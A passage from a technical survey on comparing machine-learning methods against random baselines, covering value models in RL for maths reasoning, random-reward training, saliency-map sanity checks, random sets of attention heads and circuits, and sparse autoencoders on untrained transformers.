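The same sampled estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, while the network reached 65% only late in training. This second comparison mostly concerns steps where the outcome is almost settled, because the average of nine results is a multiple of one-ninth and so can never be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The network often gave high values to hopeless solutions and low values to promising ones, and its errors grew as solutions got longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network had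 memorised early steps, which resemble the training data, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later ones.

VinePPO replaces the value network with the sampled estimates and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. Each update takes up to twice as long for DeepSeekMath 7B and five times as long for RhoMath 1.1B, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in two thirds of the total time for DeepSeekMath and one third for RhoMath. Since the two methods differ only in their value estimates, PPO's poor estimates were limiting its performance.

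*VinePPO* describes the sampled estimates as unbiased. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, adds that they are unbiased only for the exact sampling procedure used, because feeding a partial solution back into a model can differ slightly from resuming the original computation. The survey recommends measuring the noise this difference adds by feeding the partial solution back in repeatedly.

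### Searching with a value model or at random

A value model can also guide a language model that has finished training. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters to do this. They cut off solutions to about 45,000 maths problems at random points and had a small reasoning model complete them, which produced 2.5 million examples. The value model learned to predict at every token whether the completed solution would be right, wrong or unfinished.

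For each partial solution, the language model writes two candidate blocks of up to 4,096 tokens, and the search keeps the one that the value model scores higher. The final answer comes from a vote among the finished solutions, each weighted by its score from the value model.

To isolate the effect of how blocks are chosen, Wang and colleagues chose them at random and kept the weighted vote. Value-guided search was more accurate than this random search across the budgets they tried, and a mixture of the two had roughly intermediate accuracy. They plot the gain without giving a number, but it can be estimated from another of their comparisons. The language model samples both blocks in the same way, so picking one at random gives the same kind of solution as ordinary sampling. Random search with a budget of 256 is therefore equivalent to a weighted vote over 128 ordinary solutions, with half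 of the computation wasted.

The table shows average accuracy on four maths competitions with a budget of 256. A plain majority vote, with no scoring model, scored 39.7%.

| Scoring model | Weighted vote only | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Reward model trained on the same dataset | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd | 41.2% | 41.6% |
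| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Search with the value model scored 2.5 points higher than a weighted vote over 256 ordinary solutions. This gain is modest, equal to three of the 120 problems, but it was positive in all four competitions. The lead over random search should be about the same or slightly larger, since random search has only 128 solutions to vote with. Weighting the vote added more, at 3.5 points. The last two models in the table added almost nothing, whether they guided the search or weighted the vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models had not been trained on reasoning this long.

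Their own value model, trained on completions from a 1.5B model, also became less useful on text unlike its training data. The search it guided beat majority voting by 5.9 points with a 7B model but by only 1.4 points with a 14B model. On AIME 2025, one of the four competitions, the 14B model scored 59.6% with the search and 67.0% with majority voting.

These results don't contradict the VinePPO test. PPO's value network has to track a language model that changes during training, and in the test it had to rank single steps. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on completions from a fixed language model and used it to compare blocks of thousands of tokens, which can differ much more in quality. Accuracy fell as they shortened the blocks, to as few as 16 tokens.

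One possible reason is that small errors add up over many choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that a value estimate can be close to the truth at every point and still guide text generation badly. In one example, a model writes a string of 0s and 1s, and the reward is the share of 1s. The estimate reflects every digit except the newest. It is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives the same value to both possible next digits, so choosing by it is no better than choosing at random. The estimate can still show whether the previous digit was a good choice, so the paper proposes an algorithm that sometimes goes back and erases what it has written.

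Random search is also a strong baseline in theorem proving. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained two models to repair failed proofs written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. At each step, the search either starts a new proof or picks a failed one to repair. The table shows how many of 660 university competition problems each model solved in 256 attempts.

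| Search | Kimina, 8B | Goedel, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, new proofs only | 10 | 41 |
| With repair, picking at random | 21 | 104 |
| With repair, picking by value | 25 | 110 |

With Goedel, random picking accounts for 63 of the 69 extra problems in the last row compared with the first. Without the random baseline, all 69 would have seemed due to the value model. Over all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and budget, the value model was ahead of random picking in nine, tied in two and behind in one. Its advantage is fairly consistent but small, and some of these combinations are larger budgets on the same problems. Li, Tian and Wang trained their value model to prefer the more promising of two proof attempts, so this result doesn't test PPO's way of training a value network either.

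### A critic that gives advice

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, also tested a critic against random choice, but their critic is a language model that gives advice in words, not a value head. In PPO, "critic" is another name for the value network.

The task was to find a good machine-learning method for a table of data. For each dataset, the researchers trained and scored 96 configurations in advance. A search had eight rounds, tried one configuration in each, and returned the one with the best validation score. The researchers then compared the AUROC of the returned configurations on separate test data. Their audit has four arms:

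| Arm | How the search picks the next configuration |
|---|---|
| No critic | At random |
| Random feedback | At random, with different random seeds |
| Critic | A language model reads the scores so far, comments on them and names a configuration |
| Oracle | It takes the untried configuration with the best validation score |

With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than random search on seven of eight datasets. AUROC was typically about 0.03 lower, but on the Adult dataset it fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Du and colleagues tested the overall result by flipping the signs of the eight differences in every possible way. Only 2 of the 256 combinations, including the real one, had an average as low as the real result (p = 0.0078).

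Random search came within 0.01 of the oracle on every dataset, so even a perfect critic could barely improve on it, while a bad one could do much worse. A poor suggestion wastes only one round, because the search keeps the best configuration it has found. Replacing all of a good search strategy's choices with random ones lowered the AUROC by less than 0.005. Deliberately bad choices did more damage, though on most datasets only when they made up at least 60% of the rounds. To do worse than random search, a critic has to steer the search away from good configurations repeatedly. In the harmful runs, the critic rarely picked the types of model that performed best.

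The loss was smaller with most stronger critics. On six of the datasets, a 14B critic scored within 0.012 of random search, though slightly below it on three. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a newer 8B model also stayed within 0.012, while a 70B model scored below random search on five of the six, by up to 0.031. Du and colleagues chose these datasets partly because the first critic did badly on them, which makes any other critic look better by comparison.

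A larger search, with 250 configurations and 20 rounds, also reduced the original critic's loss. The loss disappeared on Adult and shrank from 0.080 to 0.004 on another dataset. The number of configurations and the number of rounds had both changed, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

Du and colleagues point out that their random-feedback arm is only a second random search. It passes no feedback through the language model, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of letting a language model choose. A better control would show the same model the same menu, with the scores shuffled among the configurations it had tried. If the search did equally badly with shuffled scores, the cause would be the model's habits rather than how it interprets the scores.

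A simple safeguard worked fairly well on average. Whenever the critic's latest suggestion failed to improve on the best result so far, the search made its next choice at random. Across six datasets, this raised the average difference relative to random search from −0.0054 to +0.0005.

### Training with random rewards

A researcher can also test the reward itself by comparing it with a baseline in which a coin toss decides each reward. Random rewards raise the probability of any piece of text as often as they lower it, so on average they shouldn't teach the model which answers are right.

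Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 with random ones. Without the random baseline, a new reward signal that raised this model's accuracy by 20 points would look like a success, even though random rewards did at least as well. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

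Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that clipping therefore strengthens what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code without running it, and random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

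Memorisation is another explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but little benefit, or even harm, for a Llama model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems before. On a new benchmark it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

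Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the base Qwen models do much worse with the official chat format than without it. If a test uses a format that doesn't suit the model, training can raise the score just by getting the model used to the format. The same random rewards barely improved the version of Qwen2.5-Math that had already been trained to follow instructions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results. They argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt, which requires no training.

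Clipping and memorisation don't fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal, and it reports gains in models outside the Qwen family. It argues that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that random rewards make many kinds of model concentrate on their most likely outputs. This could raise accuracy even though the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, for the same reason that a majority vote usually beats a single random sample.

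Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the gain depends only on which answers happen to be rewarded. They trained two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same written answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. One version was from the end of general pre-training, and the other was from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. They tested the models on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models could not have memorised.

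| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more on average from identical training, so the effect depends on the model being trained as well as on the quality of the answers. The evidence is weaker for answers from the earlier version, because the run that reached 80% accounts for almost all of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each. Reporting the best run also relies on knowing the correct answers, because a researcher can identify that run only by checking its answers against them.

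In ordinary training, where each model writes its own answers, random rewards raised the later version's accuracy by 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs produced most of this gain. The earlier version gained 4.3 points from random rewards and 79.5 from correct ones, so a good reward signal would be easy to tell from a random one on that version. Across twelve saved versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. A random-reward result from one model is therefore a poor baseline for another, and a single run can be misleading even for the same model.

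Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs with random rewards. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Neither condition gave the model a maths problem to learn from, so the gain must have come from strengthening habits that the instruction brought out.

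## Attribution scores against random rankings and random components

An attribution method always ranks something first, even if its scores are noise. Researchers rarely know which parts of an input a network relies on, so they can't check most rankings against a correct one. They can still check whether a method beats a random ranking, and whether its scores change when the network changes.

### How gradients rank pixels

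Much of this work began with image classifiers. A classifier gives each class a score S, and the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ measures how fast S changes as pixel xᵢ gets brighter. Plotting the gradient for every pixel gives a saliency map.

Some methods also take the pixel's own value into account. Gradient × input multiplies the two. Integrated gradients uses the average gradient along a straight path from a blank image x̄ to the real image x:

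score = (x − x̄) × (average gradient between x̄ and x)

Suppose S = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the gradient method ranks x₁ first. Gradient × input gives 3 and 10, as does integrated gradients with the baseline x̄ = 0, so both rank x₂ first. Both rankings are valid because the gradient measures how sensitive S is to each input, while the other two methods measure how much each input contributes to the total of 13.

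Guided backpropagation sets negative gradient values to zero at each unit on the way back from the output to the pixels, which makes the maps look cleaner. GradCAM gives a coarser map based on the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the guided backpropagation map.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In the label test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

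Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

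For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The correlation stayed high if they used absolute values, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers. The input causes this. In a picture of a digit on a black background, for example, the background pixels are zero, so their product with any gradient is zero and the digit shows up even if the gradient is random.

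### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a map from a random network and a correct map from a trained one may both highlight the digit. The two maps can then look alike even if the method responds to the weights.

They therefore designed tasks where a correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but both photographs on a random network. It also passed a task in which the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.

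These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to the weights, although they come from a few simple tasks and mostly from looking at example maps. They don't show that it is a good tool for the original tasks, where its maps barely changed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. They worry that once the tasks are well designed, the test may be too easy to show which method is better.

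*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects to how the test compares maps and argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. For instance, when only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond most strongly to the same parts of the image, so even a good map may keep some of its structure.

Passing is also weak evidence. A method that drew fresh random noise for every network would pass easily, since its maps would never match. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) finds that methods based on removing parts of the input reliably pass the weight test, but passing alone doesn't show that their rankings are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent checklist for reporting attributions, treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient.

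### Removing the important pixels

A more direct test is to remove the pixels a method ranks highest and see whether the classifier gets worse. But a classifier may get worse because it has never seen images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed.

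Their method, remove-and-retrain, therefore trains new networks from scratch after each removal, five for each setting. An artificial example shows what goes wrong without this step. Only four of the 16 features in the data were informative, and the researchers used the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve useless features were gone.

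The table gives accuracy after the researchers removed the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest. Lower accuracy is better, because a good ranking should put the pixels the classifier needs at the top.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector (Sobel) | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
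| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The three basic methods did worse than a random ranking on every dataset at this level. Guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when the researchers removed only 10% of the pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help the gradient method. On Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, accuracy was still 65.0% after the researchers removed the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest.

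SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also use 15 noisy copies, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Both did far better than random. Squaring matters partly because the basic methods rank pixels by signed value, which puts a pixel that strongly lowers the class score last. With squared scores from a single map, the basic methods did slightly better than random. Ranking by signed value therefore caused part of their failure, but it doesn't explain most of the gain from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

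Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but they noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A retrained network can often fill small gaps from neighbouring pixels, but it can't recover a whole missing bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by this test alone, because the results also depend on how smooth the maps are and on the structure of the data. Random patches would be a fairer baseline than random pixels for a method that removes solid regions.

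Another problem is that an attribution method is supposed to describe the original network, but retraining measures whether the removed pixels contained information that a new network can't find elsewhere. If two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only one of them, a perfect ranking puts that one first. Removing it doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy, though, because the new network can use the other pixel.

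### Images with known important pixels

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, avoided removing pixels by generating images in which they knew which pixels were important. Each image contained T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background, and a network had to classify the image by these shapes. They compared 16 attribution methods with uniform random scores, two edge detectors and the image itself. One measure was the share of total importance assigned to the shapes.

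Many popular methods often failed to do significantly better than these baselines. When the background was smooth noise and the shape could appear anywhere, an edge detector called the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods. The researchers advise some caution about this case because they made the shapes very bright so that the networks could learn the task, and bright shapes are also easy for an edge detector to find.

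The scores also depend on how the study defines importance. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first. The second pixel alone contains no information about the label, so the benchmark counts giving it importance as an error, even though the classifier uses it. Such pixels, called suppressors, are common when the background is smooth. A method can therefore score low because the network used pixels outside the shape and the method correctly reported this.

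These early tests covered a few methods and mostly small or old image networks, and researchers have since looked more closely at what drives the scores. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on no images. Networks trained under the first condition clearly relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common on cats and dogs.

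When a test image had a watermark, five attribution methods all gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever network they were explaining. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training, rather than equally common on both animals, explained only 2% to 3%. The difference between the networks was in the right direction and statistically clear, but far too small for anyone to tell from a single map which network had learned the shortcut.

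Some of the importance could be genuine even for a network that had never seen a watermark, because adding one to the test images slightly lowered that network's accuracy. This is less plausible for the network trained with watermarks on half the images of each animal, whose AUROC was nearly the same with watermarks on half the test images (0.886) as without them (0.892). The researchers also reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values. The images contained the same information, but two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it.

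### The chance level of an overlap score

In genomics, researchers often know which part of the input should matter. Proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA at short patterns called motifs. A network learns to recognise sequences that a given protein binds, and researchers check whether an attribution method identifies the motif. They find the motif-length stretch of DNA with the highest total attribution and measure what share of it overlaps the motif.

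A random stretch will sometimes overlap too. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, give a formula for how much. A stretch of length L can start at N − L + 1 places in a sequence of length N. As it slides past a motif away from the ends, it overlaps by 1, 2, and so on up to L positions, then back down to 1, which adds up to L². Dividing by the number of places, and by L to get a share, gives

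chance level = L / (N − L + 1)

With sequences of 512 letters, the chance level is 0.020 for the protein MAX, whose motif has 10 letters, and 0.038 for CTCF, whose motif has 19. An overlap of 0.03 would be above chance for MAX but below it for CTCF. Across 268 proteins, the chance level varies 3.6-fold, entirely because the motifs differ in length.

The design of the dataset can raise it further. Researchers usually cut out sequences around the place where the protein binds, so motifs cluster near the middle. A guess that follows their typical positions, without looking at the letters, gets an overlap of 0.070 for CTCF. Han and Kim use this higher level, π, to correct the measured overlap s:

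adjusted score = (s − π) / (1 − π)

The adjusted score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect overlap. An earlier study had classed the protein GATA1 as a partial failure and used another, MAX, as an example of success. On Han and Kim's own networks, the overlap for GATA1 was 0.502 and π was 0.044, so its adjusted score is 0.479. This is the second highest of five proteins, ahead of MAX at 0.314. SP1 and TBP scored about −0.04, no better than chance.

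The correction had little to do with GATA1's new position, because its overlap of 0.502 was already the second highest. Subtracting a few hundredths makes the most difference to scores near zero. The ranking is also less certain than it looks from a single score, because GATA1's adjusted score ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 over five training runs and was about level with MAX's in two of them. Still, GATA1 is clearly not a failure, since its score was far above chance in all five runs.

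For SP1 and TBP, there may have been nothing for the attribution method to detect. The TBP network gave completely random DNA an average binding score of 0.983, compared with 0.745 for real binding sites. It can't be relying much on the motif, so a correct attribution would not highlight the motif.

Han and Kim also found a clear case of the problem retraining is meant to solve. They masked letters in CTCF's sequences, starting with those the attribution method ranked highest, without retraining the network. The average prediction rose from 0.676 to 0.767 after they masked 128 of the 512 letters. At the first step, masking 32 letters at random lowered the average prediction more than masking the 32 "most important" ones. The mask itself raised the network's prediction of binding, so these changes in prediction are a poor measure of the ranking.

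### Random sets of attention heads

Researchers also rank a model's internal components, such as attention heads, the connections between them, or SAE features. They then change the top-ranked components and see whether the output changes. As a baseline, they change a random set of components in the same way.

The random set should be the same size as the discovered set, because changing more components usually has a larger effect. It should also come from the same layers. Suppose the heads that process images are mostly in the middle layers. A random set drawn from the whole model would include many heads that have little to do with images, so the discovered set could beat it just by being in the right layers, even if its heads matter no more than others in those layers.

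In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) applied this comparison to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Researchers usually look for heads that attend to the relevant part of an image by measuring how much of each head's attention falls on the region a question is about, then keeping the highest-scoring heads. Kadir and Sonntag varied the type of question, the images and the tokens whose attention they measured, which gave 12 sets of 100 heads. For each set, they drew random sets with the same number of heads in every layer, excluding the discovered heads.

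They tested the sets in two ways. For steering, they showed the model four pictures in a grid and forced the heads to attend to only one of them:

steering score = P(right answer | heads on the right picture) − P(right answer | heads on a wrong picture)

For masking, they stopped the heads from attending to the image at all and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They subtracted the fall for an unrelated image to remove the general effect of the intervention.

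No discovered set steered the model significantly better than its random sets, with p-values from 0.14 to 1. Random sets in the same layers had steering scores from −0.34 to +0.84. The set that mattered most in the masking test had a steering score of 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Two earlier papers on such heads each used a single random set as the baseline, which is almost uninformative when random results vary this much.

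On a separate group of 11 tasks, one discovered set of heads had a steering score of 0.139, while a random set from the same layers reached 0.102, or 73% of the effect. The difference of 0.037 is statistically significant across questions. But this comparison also used only one random set, so another draw could have given a quite different percentage. The result still shows that most of a steering effect can remain when the heads are chosen at random.

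The masking test gave a much clearer result. Masking two of the discovered sets lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.116 and 0.126 more than for an unrelated image. For 250 random sets, this difference averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.007, so the discovered sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Both discovered sets came from questions that name an object, such as "Find the truck", with attention measured from the words of the question.

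The number of random sets mattered here too, because 20 sets can't give a p-value low enough to remain significant after correction for 12 tests. With 250 sets, the corrected p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold. Masking as many as 400 random heads produced a score of only 0.025, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result either.

Kadir and Sonntag used the very strong steering of earlier work, which gives the chosen picture virtually all of the heads' attention to the image. A small trial suggests that several discovered sets do better than random ones when the steering is weaker. So these results show that strong enough steering can work through many different sets of heads, not that the discovered heads are useless for steering.

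### Random circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to perform a task by itself. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and other units. To run a circuit alone, the researchers replace the activations on every other connection with those from a similar input that lacks the key information. For the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", they use a version that starts in 1901, which no longer requires an end year above 73.

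They tested four circuits that other researchers had found in language models. One completes the sentence about Mary and John from earlier, and another picks a plausible end year for the war. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, so that "Durs" is followed by "ley" if "Dursley" appeared before. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code. They also tested two circuits they knew were correct, because someone had built the networks by hand to contain them.

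Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

| Test | What an ideal circuit does | Published circuits that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Scores higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower | None |
| Independence | Leaves behind a network whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Contains no connection that matters as little as one added at random | Induction, docstring |

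The two hand-built circuits passed all three tests, which suggests the tests are not impossibly strict. But a pass isn't proof, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The failures are more informative. About half the connections in the circuit for years and about 20% of those in the circuit for names could be removed with little effect on how well each circuit reproduced the full model.

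The other two tests are easier and compare the circuit with 100 random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits. The result depends heavily on the size of the random circuits, because one that contains every connection is the model itself. The circuits for names and years still beat random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, while the induction and docstring circuits beat those with 30%. All four are therefore much better than random parts of the model, though none is a perfect substitute for it.

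The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. Those random circuits can include some of the docstring circuit's own connections, which makes the test harder to pass. Shi and colleagues matched the number of connections but built the random circuits from random paths through the network, without matching layers, so some of the advantage in either test could come from the layers a circuit occupies.

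The damage also depended on how the researchers removed connections. For the name and year circuits, replacing activations in the entire model with those from the altered sentence did less damage than replacing them in the circuit alone. This didn't happen when they set the activations to zero.

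## Sparse autoencoder features against random dictionaries

Attention heads are part of the model, but SAE features come from a second network trained on the model's activations. Researchers can therefore train an SAE on a model with random weights, or apply a partly or fully random SAE to a trained model.

### How researchers train and score an SAE

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a list of activations x and calculates a value for every feature:

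z = f(W x + b)

W and b are learned, and f sets small values to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. The decoder gives each feature a direction dⱼ and rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant

The set of directions is called the dictionary. The standard training loss is

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps few features active. Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the k highest activations for each token, BatchTopK keeps the highest activations across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

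Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. In automated explanation, one language model describes the texts on which a feature is active, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Sparse probing picks one or a few features that differ most between texts with and without some property, and trains a probe only on those. In causal editing, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check whether the model places Paris in Japan while its other answers about Paris, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

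### SAEs on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each:

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Re-randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
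| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, but with the trained vectors for each token |
| Step 0 | Used Pythia's own weights from before training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector |

In the control, the same word has a different vector each time it appears, so no description of the text should predict when a feature is active.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B explain them. The same model then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in an example were the ones that activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the AUROCs for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to 0.5. The trained and randomised models were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. On the smallest models, the randomised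 versions had lower explanation scores than the trained ones. Because the study sampled only 100 features per SAE and repeated runs only for the smallest model, it could easily miss a modest difference in the larger ones.

The features of trained and randomised models differed more than their scores. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training, one feature in layer 12 was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about staff at a tennis club, medical training devices or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe, but a model can produce it without understanding the text. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in randomised models. In randomised models, features with a wider spread tended to have worse explanations. Some features in trained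 models were active on many different tokens and still had good explanations, but an average over all features hides them.

The first version of the paper was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a title about the metrics instead. This version states that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that high average explanation scores are not enough to show that they do. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the spread over tokens did distinguish the two kinds of model.

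Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which a random model did clearly worse. In one, explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer language model from a random one. In the other, SAEs recovered far more structure from a model trained on chess games than from an untrained copy. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare in the data the way a particular word is.

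### How structure in text survives random layers

A linear probe works on a random network because the activations still identify the words. An SAE needs something more specific, which is that each list of activations is close to a sum of a few directions from a larger set. Heap and colleagues show with a simple model that random layers can preserve this too. Suppose the input is

x = Dz + noise

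where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

Multiplying x = Dz by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the same few entries of z active. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find the same features as one trained on x. Text is a sparse input because each position contains one token out of tens of thousands.

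Random layers may also make their input look sparser than it is. The researchers passed both structured data and plain Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before the network, an SAE needed far less activity to rebuild the structured data than the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, and even the noise had become fairly easy to rebuild from a few features. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in real models. The control suggests that sparsity alone doesn't produce good explanations, which also require a consistent link between the words and their vectors.

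### A synthetic test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each example by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave each SAE the correct number of total and active features. The fourth design in the table, Matryoshka, learns a series of nested dictionaries.

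| SAE design | True features recovered, all equally common | True features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful designs explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%.

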